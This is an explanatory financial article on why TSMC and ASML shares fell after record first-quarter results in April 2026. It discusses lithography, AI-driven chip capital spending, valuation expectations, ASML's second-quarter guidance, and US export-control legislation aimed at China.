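# Why TSMC and ASML shares fell after strong results in April 2026

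## What the two companies do and why good results can lower a share price

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Both companies reported strong first-quarter results in April 2026, and both shares fell. ASML raised its sales forecast for the year on Wednesday 15 April, yet its shares lost 4.2% that day, according to Reuters' *European equities dip as investors track Mideast updates, corporate earnings* (2026). TSMC reported a record quarter on Thursday, with net profit up 58% from a year earlier. Its New York shares were down 3.2% during Thursday's trading, according to MarketBeat (2026), and its Taipei shares fell NT$55 to NT$2,030 on Friday, according to Chiang's *TSMC Drops 55 NTD, Taiwan Stocks Fall 327 Points* (2026). The financial blog Zerohedge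 headlined its post on the fall *Taiwan Semi Slides Despite Record Results In Warning Sign For Chip Companies*.

### The foundry and its machine supplier

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. In 1987, TSMC pioneered the business of running a foundry without selling chips of its own, which lets companies such as Nvidia and Apple hand over their designs without helping a competitor. TSMC says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. The category it calls high-performance computing, which includes chips for PCs, tablets and games consoles as well as AI chips, brought in 58% of that year's revenue, and smartphones brought in 29%.

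TSMC's share of the foundry market depends on how the market is defined. The research firm TrendForce put it at 69.9% of 2025 sales, against 7.2% for second-placed Samsung, Focus Taiwan reported. TSMC puts its share at 40% because it also counts packaging, testing, mask-making and companies that manufacture their own non-memory chips as part of the market.

Investors can buy TSMC shares in Taipei or buy its American depositary receipts (ADRs) in New York. ADRs are certificates that a US bank issues against foreign shares. Each TSMC ADR represents five Taipei shares, and TSMC (2026) reported quarterly earnings consistent with that ratio, at NT$22.08 per share and US$3.49 per ADR. At the close on 16 April, five Taipei shares cost about $329 at the exchange rate in TSMC's forecast, while the ADR traded at about $363 later that day. New York buyers were paying roughly a tenth more for the same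 claim on the company, so a percentage fall in one market may not match the fall in the other.

ASML's business is lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints the pattern. A chipmaker coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, and the machine projects light through a mask that carries the pattern, shrinking the image onto the wafer. Baking and developing fix the image, and gases then etch away the unwanted material. The chipmaker repeats the cycle for every layer of the chip, and a finished wafer can take up to six months. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, gives the rule for the smallest feature a machine can print, known as the Rayleigh criterion:

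CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD is the size of the feature, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how well the optics gather and focus light. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the optics and the process. To make smaller features, a chipmaker therefore needs a shorter wavelength or a larger numerical aperture.

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines work at wavelengths of 193 nanometres and above. They still print most layers in microchips, and Canon and Nikon sell competing models. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use much shorter wavelengths and can print in one exposure a layer that would need several on a DUV machine. Its newest type, High-NA EUV, raises the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which by the formula shrinks the smallest feature by 40% if nothing else changes.

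ASML sells few of these machines, at very high prices. ASML's *Financial performance*, part of the same annual report, lists 48 EUV systems in 2025 sales. Each can cost $300 million, according to RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders*. If a few deliveries slip past the end of a quarter, they can noticeably reduce that quarter's sales.

### How AI spending reaches ASML

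The chain begins with companies that need computing power to build or use AI models. Much of that power comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which build data centres and fill them with processors. They buy many of these processors from designers such as Nvidia and design some themselves. The designers order the processors from TSMC. When TSMC expects more orders than its factories can handle, it builds more factories and buys machines for them, including some of the most expensive from ASML. Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on factories, machines or data centres, and at each step in the chain one company's spending becomes another's revenue.

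Both companies described this chain in January 2026. Manufacturing Dive reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said growing use of AI models was driving a need for "more and more computation", and with it demand for the most advanced chips. Later that month ASML (2026) announced record orders, which it attributed to customers becoming more confident that AI demand would last and raising their plans for new capacity. By April, ASML (2026) was reporting that demand for chips exceeded supply and that customers were speeding up those plans.

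ASML is at the far end of the supply chain, where a change in growth has an outsized effect. A chipmaker buys most of its new machines to expand output or to move to a finer generation of chips. If its output stays at a record level but stops growing, it can keep using the machines it has. ASML's sales can therefore fall while its customers' sales hold steady. Among its stated risks, ASML warns that its business depends in large part on chipmakers' capital spending, which may decline. Servicing and upgrades, a quarter of its 2025 sales, partly offset the effect.

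This is why investors read the two sets of results together. ASML's order book is evidence of what chipmakers plan to build, and TSMC's capex forecast, published a day later, is a direct check on it. ASML does not name its largest customer, which accounted for €7.8 billion, or 23.9%, of its 2025 sales, but sales by region suggest it is TSMC. Taiwan accounted for 25.5% of sales and South Korea for 25.0%, but Samsung and SK Hynix shared the South Korean portion, so neither is likely to have reached 23.9%.

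TSMC's capital spending affects the two companies' shareholders differently, however. Barchart (2026) reported that TSMC was now aiming for the upper end of its range of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. That spending is potential revenue for ASML. It is a sign of demand for TSMC, but also a cost that the new factories have to earn back over many years, and Barchart counted the higher spending among the reasons TSMC's shares fell.

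ASML's dependence on TSMC showed a week after the results. TSMC's Kevin Zhang said that its coming A13 generation of chips would not need High-NA machines, which he considered too costly, and that TSMC would not use the machines in mass production before 2029, according to Benzinga's *Taiwan Semiconductor Snub Wipes $16 Billion Off ASML* (2026). ASML had expected them to start supporting high-volume production in 2027. Its shares fell 3%, losing about €14 billion in market value, according to Yahoo Finance's *ASML Loses Nearly $17 Billion of Value as TSMC Shuns Top-End Machines*.

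Still, TSMC's purchases only partly indicate how ASML's sales will do. Memory makers accounted for half of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2026, and South Korea for 45%, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Strong demand from memory makers can support ASML's sales in a quarter when TSMC buys little, and heavy buying by TSMC can make up for weak demand from memory makers.

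### Expectations already in the price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. If investors expect those profits to grow quickly, they have already bid up the share price. Results they expected give them no new reason to buy, so the price responds to the difference between the news and their expectations.

The usual measure of expectations is the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts. It varies between data providers because each polls a somewhat different group of analysts. ASML's first-quarter sales were €8.77 billion, about 2.5% above the consensus of €8.55 billion in Newsquawk's *Daily European Equity Opening News* (2026), but less than 1% above the €8.7 billion consensus that Oninvest gave.

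Guidance is a company's own published forecast, usually a range. Analysts start from it but make their own forecasts, which may already be higher, so a company can raise its guidance without telling them much that is new. In January ASML forecast 2026 sales of €34 billion to €39 billion, and in April it raised the range to €36 billion to €40 billion. The midpoint rose by €1.5 billion, to €38 billion. But analysts were already forecasting €37.7 billion, according to LSEG figures quoted by RTÉ, so they already expected €1.2 billion of the increase.

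The growth built into a share price is harder to see. A common rough gauge is the price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. Investors who pay 40 times earnings usually expect earnings to rise a lot. In late January ASML traded at 42 times its expected 2026 earnings and Nvidia at 25 times, according to Yahoo Finance's *Is chip giant ASML about to hit a ceiling*. Barchart put TSMC at about 26 times expected earnings in April, well above its five-year median. Duprey's *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News?* gives "roughly 50 times" for ASML, but it uses the previous year's profits. That makes the ratio higher for a growing company, so the figure is not comparable with TSMC's 26.

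A hypothetical company shows how a share price can reasonably fall after a good report. Analysts expect the company to earn €10 a share this year. Investors think earnings will then grow by 20% a year for five years, after which the share will sell for 20 times earnings. They want a return of 10% a year, and for simplicity the company pays no dividend. Earnings in the fifth year would be 10 × 1.2⁵, or €24.88 a share, and the share would then sell for €498. To earn 10% a year, a buyer could pay 498 / 1.1⁵, or €309, today.

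The company now reports €10.30, beating the consensus by 3%. But its outlook leads investors to expect growth of 19% a year instead of 20%.

| | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share this year | €10.00 (consensus) | €10.30 (reported) |
| Expected growth for five years | 20% a year | 19% a year |
| Earnings per share in the fifth year | €24.88 | €24.58 |
| Share price then, at 20 times earnings | €498 | €492 |
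| Fair price today | €309 | €305 |

The fair price fell by 1.2% even though profit was better than anyone forecast. The extra profit raises every later year's earnings by 3%, but the slower growth compounds and lowers earnings by about 4% by the fifth year. A drop in growth to 19.3% would have been enough to cancel the benefit of the extra profit, and a drop to 18% would have cut the fair price by 5%, to €293.

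The effect depends heavily on how long investors expect the boom to last. If they had expected two years of fast growth instead of five, the same report would have raised the fair price by about 1%. With no growth at all, the same calculation gives a price of €124, so about 60% of the original €309 was payment for growth that had not yet happened. Shares with high price-earnings ratios are exposed in this way because so much of their value comes from profits expected in later years.

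This explanation is hard to test against real falls, because nobody can observe the growth rate that investors have in mind, and after any fall it is easy to suppose that the rate slipped by just the right amount. The explanation needs support from something on record beforehand, such as a consensus figure that the new guidance failed to reach. The required return can also change for reasons unrelated to the company. If investors in the example had wanted 10.5% a year instead of 10%, the fair price would have dropped by 2% even without any results. In April 2026 the war with Iran and the high price of oil were depressing European shares in general, and the STOXX 600, a broad European index, lost 0.4% on the day ASML reported.

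### Selling on the news

Some investors buy a share in the days before results only because they expect good results to push the price up. Once the results are out, they have no reason to keep it. If many of them sell at once and few new buyers appear, the price falls even if nobody has changed a forecast. Traders call this "sell on the news" or "buy the rumour, sell the news".

Commentators applied the phrase to both companies. Duprey used it for ASML, whose shares had risen steadily for two weeks before the report and, according to RTÉ, 40% since the start of the year. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex's gains eroded as TSMC falls to negative territory* (2026) described TSMC's fall in Taipei on Friday as investors selling on news, and quoted Kevin Su, an analyst at Hua Nan Securities, as saying the stock "had soared in recent sessions".

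Early trading on the two days largely fits this account. ASML's shares rose by 1.5% before turning down, Oninvest reported. TSMC's ADRs gained more than 1% in overnight trading after the results, according to Stocktwits' *TSM Stock Spikes Overnight*, then fell by more than that in the main session. But the same pattern would also appear if investors reacted first to the headline profit and only later to the outlook. Something similar had happened to ASML in January, when its shares reached a new high on record orders but ended the day 2% down amid questions about whether it could build enough machines to fill them. Yahoo Finance quoted the investment manager Han Dieperink at the time as saying much of the good news was "already priced in".

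The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If investors have lowered their estimate of growth, the share price should stay lower until new information arrives. If short-term holders were selling to take profits, the selling should end within days and the price should recover. Selling on the news is also a doubtful general explanation, because traders who could rely on a fall after good results would sell the day before, causing the price to fall before the news.

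## What investors expected by mid-April 2026

By the time ASML and TSMC reported earnings in April, investors had known for three months that both companies were preparing for a bigger AI boom than analysts had forecast.

### The January results

TSMC reported first, on 15 January. Its net profit for the last quarter of 2025 was NT$505.7 billion, up 35% from a year earlier, according to TSMC (2026). On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Wendell Huang, set capital spending for 2026 at $52 billion to $56 billion, against $40.9 billion in 2025 and $29.8 billion in 2024. The market had expected $48 billion to $50 billion, according to Dolphin Research (2026), and shares in ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials rallied after the call. The sales forecast, by contrast, matched analysts' forecasts: Wei, the chief executive,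 expected revenue to grow by close to 30% in dollars in 2026.

On the same call, Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Wei, TSMC's chief executive, about investors' worry that AI was a bubble. Wei replied that he was "also very nervous about it", because investing so much without care would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He said he had spent three or four months questioning customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he had checked that they could afford what they were ordering. When asked whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he did not know, but that AI demand looked to him as if it would last for many years.

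On 28 January, ASML (2026) reported fourth-quarter net bookings, the value of the orders it accepted, of €13.2 billion, up from €5.4 billion in the previous quarter. Analysts had expected €6.95 billion, according to Newsquawk (2026), or €6.32 billion, according to the Visible Alpha consensus cited in Rallies' *ASML Posts €13.2B Q4 Bookings, Unveils €12B Buyback and Raises 2026 Guidance* (2026). Orders waiting for delivery stood at €38.8 billion, about 19 months of machine sales at the 2025 rate.

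ASML's sales forecast for 2026 was much closer to expectations. The midpoint of its range, €36.5 billion, matched the consensus that Newsquawk gave. Investors therefore learned about the longer term mainly from the orders, which ASML was about to stop publishing.

### The end of the bookings figure

ASML said in January 2025 that it would stop reporting quarterly bookings after 2025 because they were too lumpy, according to Trade The News' *Reports Q1 Net €2.76B v €2.58Be, Rev €8.77B v €8.55Be* (2026). Orders more than doubled between the last two quarters for which it reported them, for example, although demand for chips almost certainly did not. ASML also blamed the bookings figure for excessive swings in its share price on results days, according to the finance site Circlo (2026).

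*TSMC & ASML earnings* (2026), by the broker FXCM, links ASML's decision to stop publishing order figures to the challenges ahead of the company. But ASML announced the decision a year before its record orders, so it is poor evidence that orders were weakening in 2026. It did leave investors with less information. In January, an unremarkable sales forecast had come with an order figure twice as high as expected, but in April they would have only the sales forecast and management's description of demand.

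On 24 March the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix disclosed that it would buy 11.95 trillion won ($7.97 billion) of EUV machines by the end of 2027. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) called it the largest single order that any ASML customer had made public. David Dao, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that it covered 30 machines and had already forecast 26, so the order was less surprising than its size suggests. ASML's shares were up only 0.9% that morning. *SK Hynix orders €6.9B in EUV tools* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that Marc Hesselink of the bank ING saw a "pull-in element" in the order, meaning that SK Hynix was ordering early to secure machines. To that extent, the order brought forward purchases that ASML could have expected later.

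News of a large Samsung order came from unnamed industry sources, and estimates of its value differed. The Technology Express' *Samsung Lands $7.4B EUV Deal for AI Chip Fab Expansion* (2026) put it at more than 10 trillion won for nearly 20 EUV machines, with deliveries from the second quarter of 2027. Circlo cited the Morningstar analyst Javier Correonero, who put Samsung's commitment at $4 billion to $5 billion. If Samsung paid what SK Hynix appears to be paying, about $266 million a machine, 20 machines would cost $5.3 billion. The higher figure may therefore include some of the DUV machines that the same factory needs. Either way, investors knew before the results that both big South Korean memory makers were buying heavily, and that many of the machines would count towards ASML's sales in 2027.

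### The war and the rebound

The war between the United States and Iran interrupted the rise in chip shares. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz pushed up energy prices and threatened supplies of helium, which chipmakers need. FXCM also warned that if the war weakened the economy, companies would spend less on advertising, which Meta and Google depend on to pay for their data centres. For 2026, Meta had planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had planned $175 billion to $185 billion. Cuts to those plans would have reduced orders for TSMC's chips and then for ASML's machines.

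ASML's shares stood at €1,185.60 (about $1,370) on the morning of the SK Hynix announcement, more than a tenth below the 52-week high of $1,547 that Circlo reported. By the eve of the results they were back near $1,500 and up more than 40% for the year.

TSMC's shares had risen 28% in Taipei since the start of the year, compared with 22% for the whole market, according to Reuters' *TSMC Seen Posting 4th Straight Quarter of Record Profits* (2026). Its lead over other Taiwanese stocks was larger than these figures suggest, because TSMC makes up more than 40% of the market by value. Without it, the market would have gained roughly 18%.

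Much of the final climb was related to Iran. On 14 April, signs of new peace talks pushed oil below $100 a barrel and lifted European shares to their highest close in over a month, according to Reuters' *European shares climb 1% to one-month highs on Middle East de-escalation hopes* (2026). ASML gained 2% that day. *TSMC shares extend strength after ADR gains* (Chang and Huang, 2026) reported that TSMC closed at a record NT$2,055 in Taipei and that its ADR then rose 2.79% in New York.

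The next day TSMC reached NT$2,080 and the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, closed at a record 36,722.14. Foreign institutions bought a net NT$55.7 billion of Taiwanese shares. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares set new high, led by TSMC* (2026) quoted Kerry Huang, an analyst at Concord Securities, who attributed the buying to better news from the Middle East and hopes that TSMC would give investors a positive update the following day. Some investors were already taking profits that morning, after the index briefly passed 37,000.

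Nobody can say exactly how much of the rise came from relief about the war and how much from hopes for TSMC's report. The relief lifted most shares, and bad news from Iran could have reversed that part of the gain whatever TSMC reported. But investors who had bought in hope of a good report could be disappointed even if peace came.

### What TSMC had already published

TSMC publishes its revenue every month, so investors can follow a quarter's sales as it goes along. TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) lists these figures for the first quarter:

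| Month | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January | 401.3 | +36.8% |
| February | 317.7 | +22.2% |
| March | 415.2 | +45.2% |

By 10 March, when TSMC (2026) released its February revenue, investors already knew 63% of the quarter's eventual revenue. The rest was not much of a surprise either. On 7 April, TrendForce's *TSMC March Revenue May Hit Record High* (2026) reported institutional investors' view that March could set a record.

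On 10 April TSMC (2026) announced first-quarter revenue of NT$1,134.1 billion, up 35.1% from a year earlier and its highest for any quarter. This was 0.8% above the NT$1,125 billion that analysts had forecast, according to Business Recorder's *TSMC's Q1 revenue jumps 35% y/y, beats market forecasts* (2026). Revenue also slightly exceeded the top of TSMC's own forecast range when the forecast was converted into Taiwan dollars, but Chang and Huang (2026), in *TSMC's Q1 sales hit fresh quarterly high*, attributed that to a weaker Taiwan dollar. In US dollars, the currency TSMC uses for its forecasts, revenue was within the range.

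TSMC's shares rose 2.3% that day. In Milan, the chipmaker STMicroelectronics gained 3.47% in a rally that Radiocor's *Europe shares end higher amid hopes for easing geopolitical tensions* (2026) attributed partly to TSMC's figures. Longport, an investment platform, said the numbers eased fears that the war would slow data centre construction. TSMC's share price therefore already reflected the record sales six days before the company presented its full results.

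TSMC had not yet published its profit, margins or new forecasts, but a record profit was close to certain. In the fourth quarter it had kept 48.3% of its revenue as net profit. The same share of first-quarter revenue would have been NT$548 billion, close to the NT$542.6 billion forecast reported by Reuters, which combined the estimates of 19 analysts and gave more weight to those who had been most accurate. Profit would have fallen short of a record only if TSMC had kept less than 44.6% of its revenue, and in January the company had told investors to expect wider margins.

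The main uncertainty about the quarter was therefore the gross margin. On revenue of this size, each extra percentage point would add about NT$11 billion to profit before tax and raise the forecast profit after tax by around 1.7%. TSMC had forecast a gross margin of 63% to 65%. The Taiwanese broker KGI expected 65.9% in its *1Q26 preview* (2026), and GF Securities expected nearly 67%, according to MetaTrader's *Why GF Securities Analysts Think You Should Buy Taiwan Semi Stock Now* (2026). Investors who followed these brokers would not have been surprised if TSMC beat its own forecast.

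### Forecasts and valuations before the results

Analysts also expected ASML to raise its guidance. Citi and UBS thought it would point to the upper end of its January range, according to Newsquawk's *European Earnings Preview* (2026). The consensus for 2026 sales had risen from €36.5 billion in January to about €37.6 billion, though the company had not changed its own forecast.

The American bank JPMorgan expected TSMC's sales to grow by 35% in 2026 and 30% in 2027, according to Zhitong Finance's *Morgan Stanley* (2026), whose headline names the wrong bank. JPMorgan thought supply would be the main limit on growth in 2026. Factories making 3-nanometre chips, the generation in shortest supply, were so full that TSMC was using older plants for some of the steps. JPMorgan expected TSMC's wafer shipments to rise by only 8% a year and the average wafer price by about 20%. Together these would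 raise revenue by about 30%. Growth in advanced packaging, the assembly of several chips into one unit, would help supply the rest of the expected increase.

A full factory protects sales if demand weakens a little, because other customers are waiting. It also limits how far sales can exceed forecasts in the next few months, because TSMC cannot make more wafers until it adds capacity. JPMorgan therefore expected second-quarter revenue to rise 6% to 8% from the first quarter, and thought TSMC might wait until July to raise its full-year forecast. The consensus was for second-quarter growth of 6% to 7%, according to KGI (2026).

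| | Company's forecast in January | Analysts' forecast before the results | Source of analysts' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, first-quarter sales | €8.2–8.9 billion | €8.69 billion | Newsquawk |
| ASML, first-quarter gross margin | 51–53% | 52.2% | Newsquawk |
| ASML, second-quarter sales | None | €9.1 billion | Trade The News |
| ASML, 2026 sales | €34–39 billion | €37.6 billion | Circlo |
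| TSMC, first-quarter net profit | None | NT$542.6 billion | Reuters |
| TSMC, second-quarter sales growth from the first | None | 6–7% | KGI |
| TSMC, 2026 sales growth in dollars | Close to 30% | 35% (JPMorgan only) | Zhitong Finance |

ASML's share price left less room for disappointment than TSMC's. The average price target of 31 analysts was $1,482.50, according to Circlo, slightly below what the shares already cost, although Bernstein's target was $1,971. Ehsan argued in *Dear ASML Stock Fans, Mark Your Calendars for April 15* that even the company's growth forecasts did not justify paying more than 42 times expected earnings. Ehsan mainly expected the shares to fall or move sideways, and thought they would gain significantly only if ASML beat forecasts, raised its guidance and showed a growing backlog. Backlog growth would be hard to judge without quarterly bookings figures. Options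 prices implied a move of about 5.5% in either direction after the results, according to Newsquawk.

Analysts still expected TSMC's shares to rise. JPMorgan's target of NT$2,400 and KGI's of NT$2,420 were 15% to 16% above the 15 April closing price of NT$2,080, and GF Securities' target of NT$2,808 was 35% above it. But these targets depended on rapid growth. KGI's target was 20 times its forecast of 2027 earnings, which implies earnings of NT$121 a share. TSMC had earned NT$66.25 a share in 2025, so KGI was forecasting growth of about 35% a year for two years. At the 15 April close, the shares traded at 31 times 2025 earnings but only 17 times KGI's forecast for 2027.

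KGI recommended the shares but warned on 9 April that high valuations, inflation from expensive oil and uncertainty about interest rates could mean "lower tolerance for missed expectations or guidance". It expected chip shares to be volatile for the next two quarters.

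## ASML's results and its fall on 15 April

ASML published its first-quarter results at 07:00 on Wednesday 15 April, two hours before trading began in Amsterdam. Sales were 13% higher than a year earlier and net profit was 17% higher, according to Maliarenko's *ASML raised its sales forecast due to the AI boom* (2026). Compared with the last quarter of 2025, however, both had fallen, as the figures from ASML show:

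| | Fourth quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €9.72 billion | €8.77 billion | −10% |
| Machine sales | €7.58 billion | €6.28 billion | −17% |
| Servicing and upgrades | €2.13 billion | €2.49 billion | +17% |
| New lithography machines sold | 94 | 67 | −29% |
| Gross margin | 52.2% | 53.0% | +0.8 points |
| Net profit | €2.84 billion | €2.76 billion | −3% |

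The drop was expected, because ASML had forecast in January that first-quarter sales would be €8.2 billion to €8.9 billion. Profit was better than analysts expected. Earnings were €7.15 a share, against a FactSet consensus of €6.60, and gross profit was €4.65 billion, against €4.54 billion in Newsquawk's (2026) preview. About two-thirds of the extra gross profit came from the wider margin and the rest from higher sales. ASML attributed the margin to very profitable upgrades, mostly software, for machines customers already owned. It did not expect those upgrades to be as strong in the second quarter, according to Dolphin Research's *ASML (Trans)* (2026), a condensed transcript of that day's investor call. Investors therefore had little reason to add the extra margin to their forecasts for later quarters.

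ASML also raised its forecast for 2026 sales from €34–39 billion to €36–40 billion. In January it had expected sales of machines other than EUV to be flat, but in its prepared remarks for the call it said it now expected them to grow because customers were adding more DUV machines to their expansion plans (ASML, 2026). It left its gross margin forecast for the year at 51% to 53%, partly because the costs of hiring and training people to build machines faster would come before the resulting sales.

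### The share price before and after the call

Before the Amsterdam market opened, Newsquawk reported that ASML's shares were down 3% in pre-market trading, which usually involves few shares. After the open, the price first rose 1.5%, then fell to about 4% below Tuesday's close, Maliarenko reported. It ended the day down 4.2%.

Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, and Roger Dassen, the finance chief, began their call with investors at 15:00. Maliarenko does not say when the shares turned from gain to loss, so the call may have prompted some of the selling. But some investors had been willing to sell at a lower price before the market opened, and the news most likely to disappoint them was already public. The 07:00 release included the second-quarter forecast, and in a video interview published with it, the two executives gave the production plan for 2027 and discussed export controls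 (ASML, 2026). On the call they mainly explained and defended what they had already announced.

The European technology sector slipped 0.3% that day, Reuters reported, but ASML made up about a third of the sector index. Without ASML, the index would have risen by roughly 1.5%, so general pessimism about technology cannot explain much of ASML's fall.

### The second-quarter forecast

ASML forecast second-quarter sales of €8.4 billion to €9.0 billion, below the roughly €9.1 billion analysts expected. The midpoint was about €400 million short, only a little more than the price of one High-NA machine (roughly $400 million, or about €340 million). At the price SK Hynix appears to be paying, that is slightly less than the price of two standard EUV machines.

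ASML sold two High-NA machines in the first quarter, and a short delay in delivering a single machine could explain most of the gap without any change in demand. The forecast may also have been cautious. First-quarter sales were about four-fifths of the way up the range ASML gave in January. Second-quarter sales at the same point in the new range would be €8.9 billion, which would halve the gap, but one quarter is weak evidence that ASML usually forecasts cautiously.

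The forecast for profit was further below expectations than the forecast for sales. ASML expected a gross margin of 51% to 52%, while analysts had expected 52.5%, according to Trade The News (2026). At the midpoints of the sales and margin forecasts, gross profit would be €4.48 billion, or 6% less than the analysts' figures imply. ASML also expected to spend about €1.5 billion on research, sales and administration, as it had in the first quarter. After those costs, operating profit would be about 9% below what analysts had expected.

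That is a noticeable miss for one quarter, but the missing profit is only about €250 million after tax, and ASML's market value fell by roughly €20 billion. A loss of that size would be justified only if growth were slowing for years, and ASML had just raised its full-year forecast. Some investors may have doubted the new forecast because it depended on a much stronger second half.

The second-quarter forecast is still the best-supported company-level reason for the fall. ASML's guidance was clearly below the figure analysts had published, and investors could see the difference two hours before trading opened.

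### China and the MATCH Act

China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 36% in the fourth quarter to 19% in the first, according to Quartz (2026). Caixin's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) treated the drop as a sign of the growing effect of US export controls, and also gave the shares for South Korea and Taiwan. Applying the percentages to ASML's total machine sales gives approximate values:

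| | Share, fourth quarter | Share, first quarter | Sales, fourth quarter | Sales, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36% | 19% | €2.7 billion | €1.2 billion |
| South Korea | 22% | 45% | €1.7 billion | €2.8 billion |
| Taiwan | 13% | 23% | €1.0 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Elsewhere | 29% | 13% | €2.2 billion | €0.8 billion |

Sales to China fell by about €1.5 billion, more than the total fall in machine sales. Sales to the rest of the world rose by about 5% because of growth in South Korea and Taiwan.

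ASML had told investors in January to expect this, forecasting that China would provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. It had made a similar forecast for 2025, but China provided about a third of sales that year, as Maliarenko noted. Investors who had hoped China would exceed the forecast again did not see that in the first quarter.

A bill in the US Congress was a bigger threat to ASML's Chinese business. ASML has never had permission to sell EUV machines in China, but it sells DUV machines there. The most advanced of these are immersion machines, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill, known as the MATCH Act, on 2 April with sponsors from both parties. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers every immersion machine,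 regardless of performance.

Under the bill, the US government would first ask allies that make such machines to match its own controls. If they had not done so within 150 days, it would claim authority over their exports of any machine containing a controlled American component, however small. Officials would then have to refuse licences to sell the machines anywhere in China, except to existing plants whose owners are not based in China or a few other countries, such as Russia and Iran.

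Officials would also have to refuse licences for servicing machines at Chinese plants that make advanced chips. The bill's definition of servicing includes repairs, software updates and training, so ASML could lose income from machines it had sold years earlier as well as from new sales. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the bill would also restrict five Chinese chip companies by law, leaving regulators no choice about whether to cover them.

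The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, named ASML, Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bill's supporters want to stop China from buying advanced tools from foreign suppliers when American toolmakers cannot sell them.

ASML said its forecast range for 2026 allowed for the possible outcomes of the export-control discussions. The bill's timetable makes that plausible. If Congress had passed the bill on the day of ASML's results, the 150 days would have ended on 12 September. At the midpoint of the forecast, China's 20% share was worth €7.6 billion for the year. If sales were spread evenly, about €2.3 billion of that would come after 12 September, slightly more than the €2 billion between the midpoint and the bottom of the range. Quartz reported that Dassen said new controls could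 push sales towards the bottom of the range, but that he thought other customers might take machines that Chinese companies could no longer buy.

That reassurance applied only to 2026. From 2027 a ban could affect a full year of sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the amount at risk at up to $9 billion, about as much as ASML expected to earn from China in all of 2026. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since some plants would be exempt and ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere. It would still be serious, because ASML's share price depends so heavily on later years.

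But investors knew about the threat before 15 April. Four senators, including the Democrat Chuck Schumer, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April, and ASML's shares rose 2% the next day. The bill is therefore a poor explanation for the fall on the 15th, unless investors learned something new about China from the results.

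Janardan Menon, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, raised a new concern. He wrote that the increase in ASML's forecast seemed to come mainly from immersion machines and that this "could partially reflect MATCH Act-related accelerated buying" by Chinese customers, RTÉ reported. If so, customers would be buying some machines in 2026 that they would otherwise have bought later, and the higher forecast would be weaker evidence of growth.

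ASML gave a different explanation on the call, saying that the extra immersion machines would go mainly to customers outside China and that China would still provide about 20% of its business. Even on those figures, China could account for about €300 million of the €1.5 billion increase in the midpoint, because its 20% share would apply to a larger total. Later evidence favours ASML's account. In November, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, still put China at about 20% of the company's sales for the year.

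On 22 April, a week after the results, the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). Baumgartner had offered a milder text for that meeting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gave allies 240 days to act instead of 150, and officials would presume that export licences should be refused but would not have to refuse every one. Under that timetable, even a law passed on 22 April would not have forced new controls on ASML until 18 December.

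In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers can use it to enact measures that might not pass alone. By late November, supporters planned to attach the MATCH Act to it, but negotiators had not settled the wording, 快科技 reported.

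The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Members of the Dutch parliament supported the government. ASML argued that a ban would encourage China to develop its own machines faster.

On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The main bill would restrict sales of Nvidia's AI chips. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the MATCH Act was still not law more than seven months after ASML's results.

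### Eighty machines in 2027

ASML planned to produce at least 60 low-NA EUV machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. RTÉ described the 2026 figure as a 25% increase, apparently comparing it with all 48 EUV machines sold in 2025, including High-NA ones. ASML reported 44 low-NA machines for 2025, so 60 would be a 36% increase and 80 would be an 82% increase from that year.

ASML had also raised the output of its main EUV model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, so 80 of the faster machines could process about 1.9 times as many wafers as the machines it shipped in 2025. It was offering the same improvement as an upgrade for machines of that model already in customers' factories, which let chipmakers raise output without waiting for new machines.

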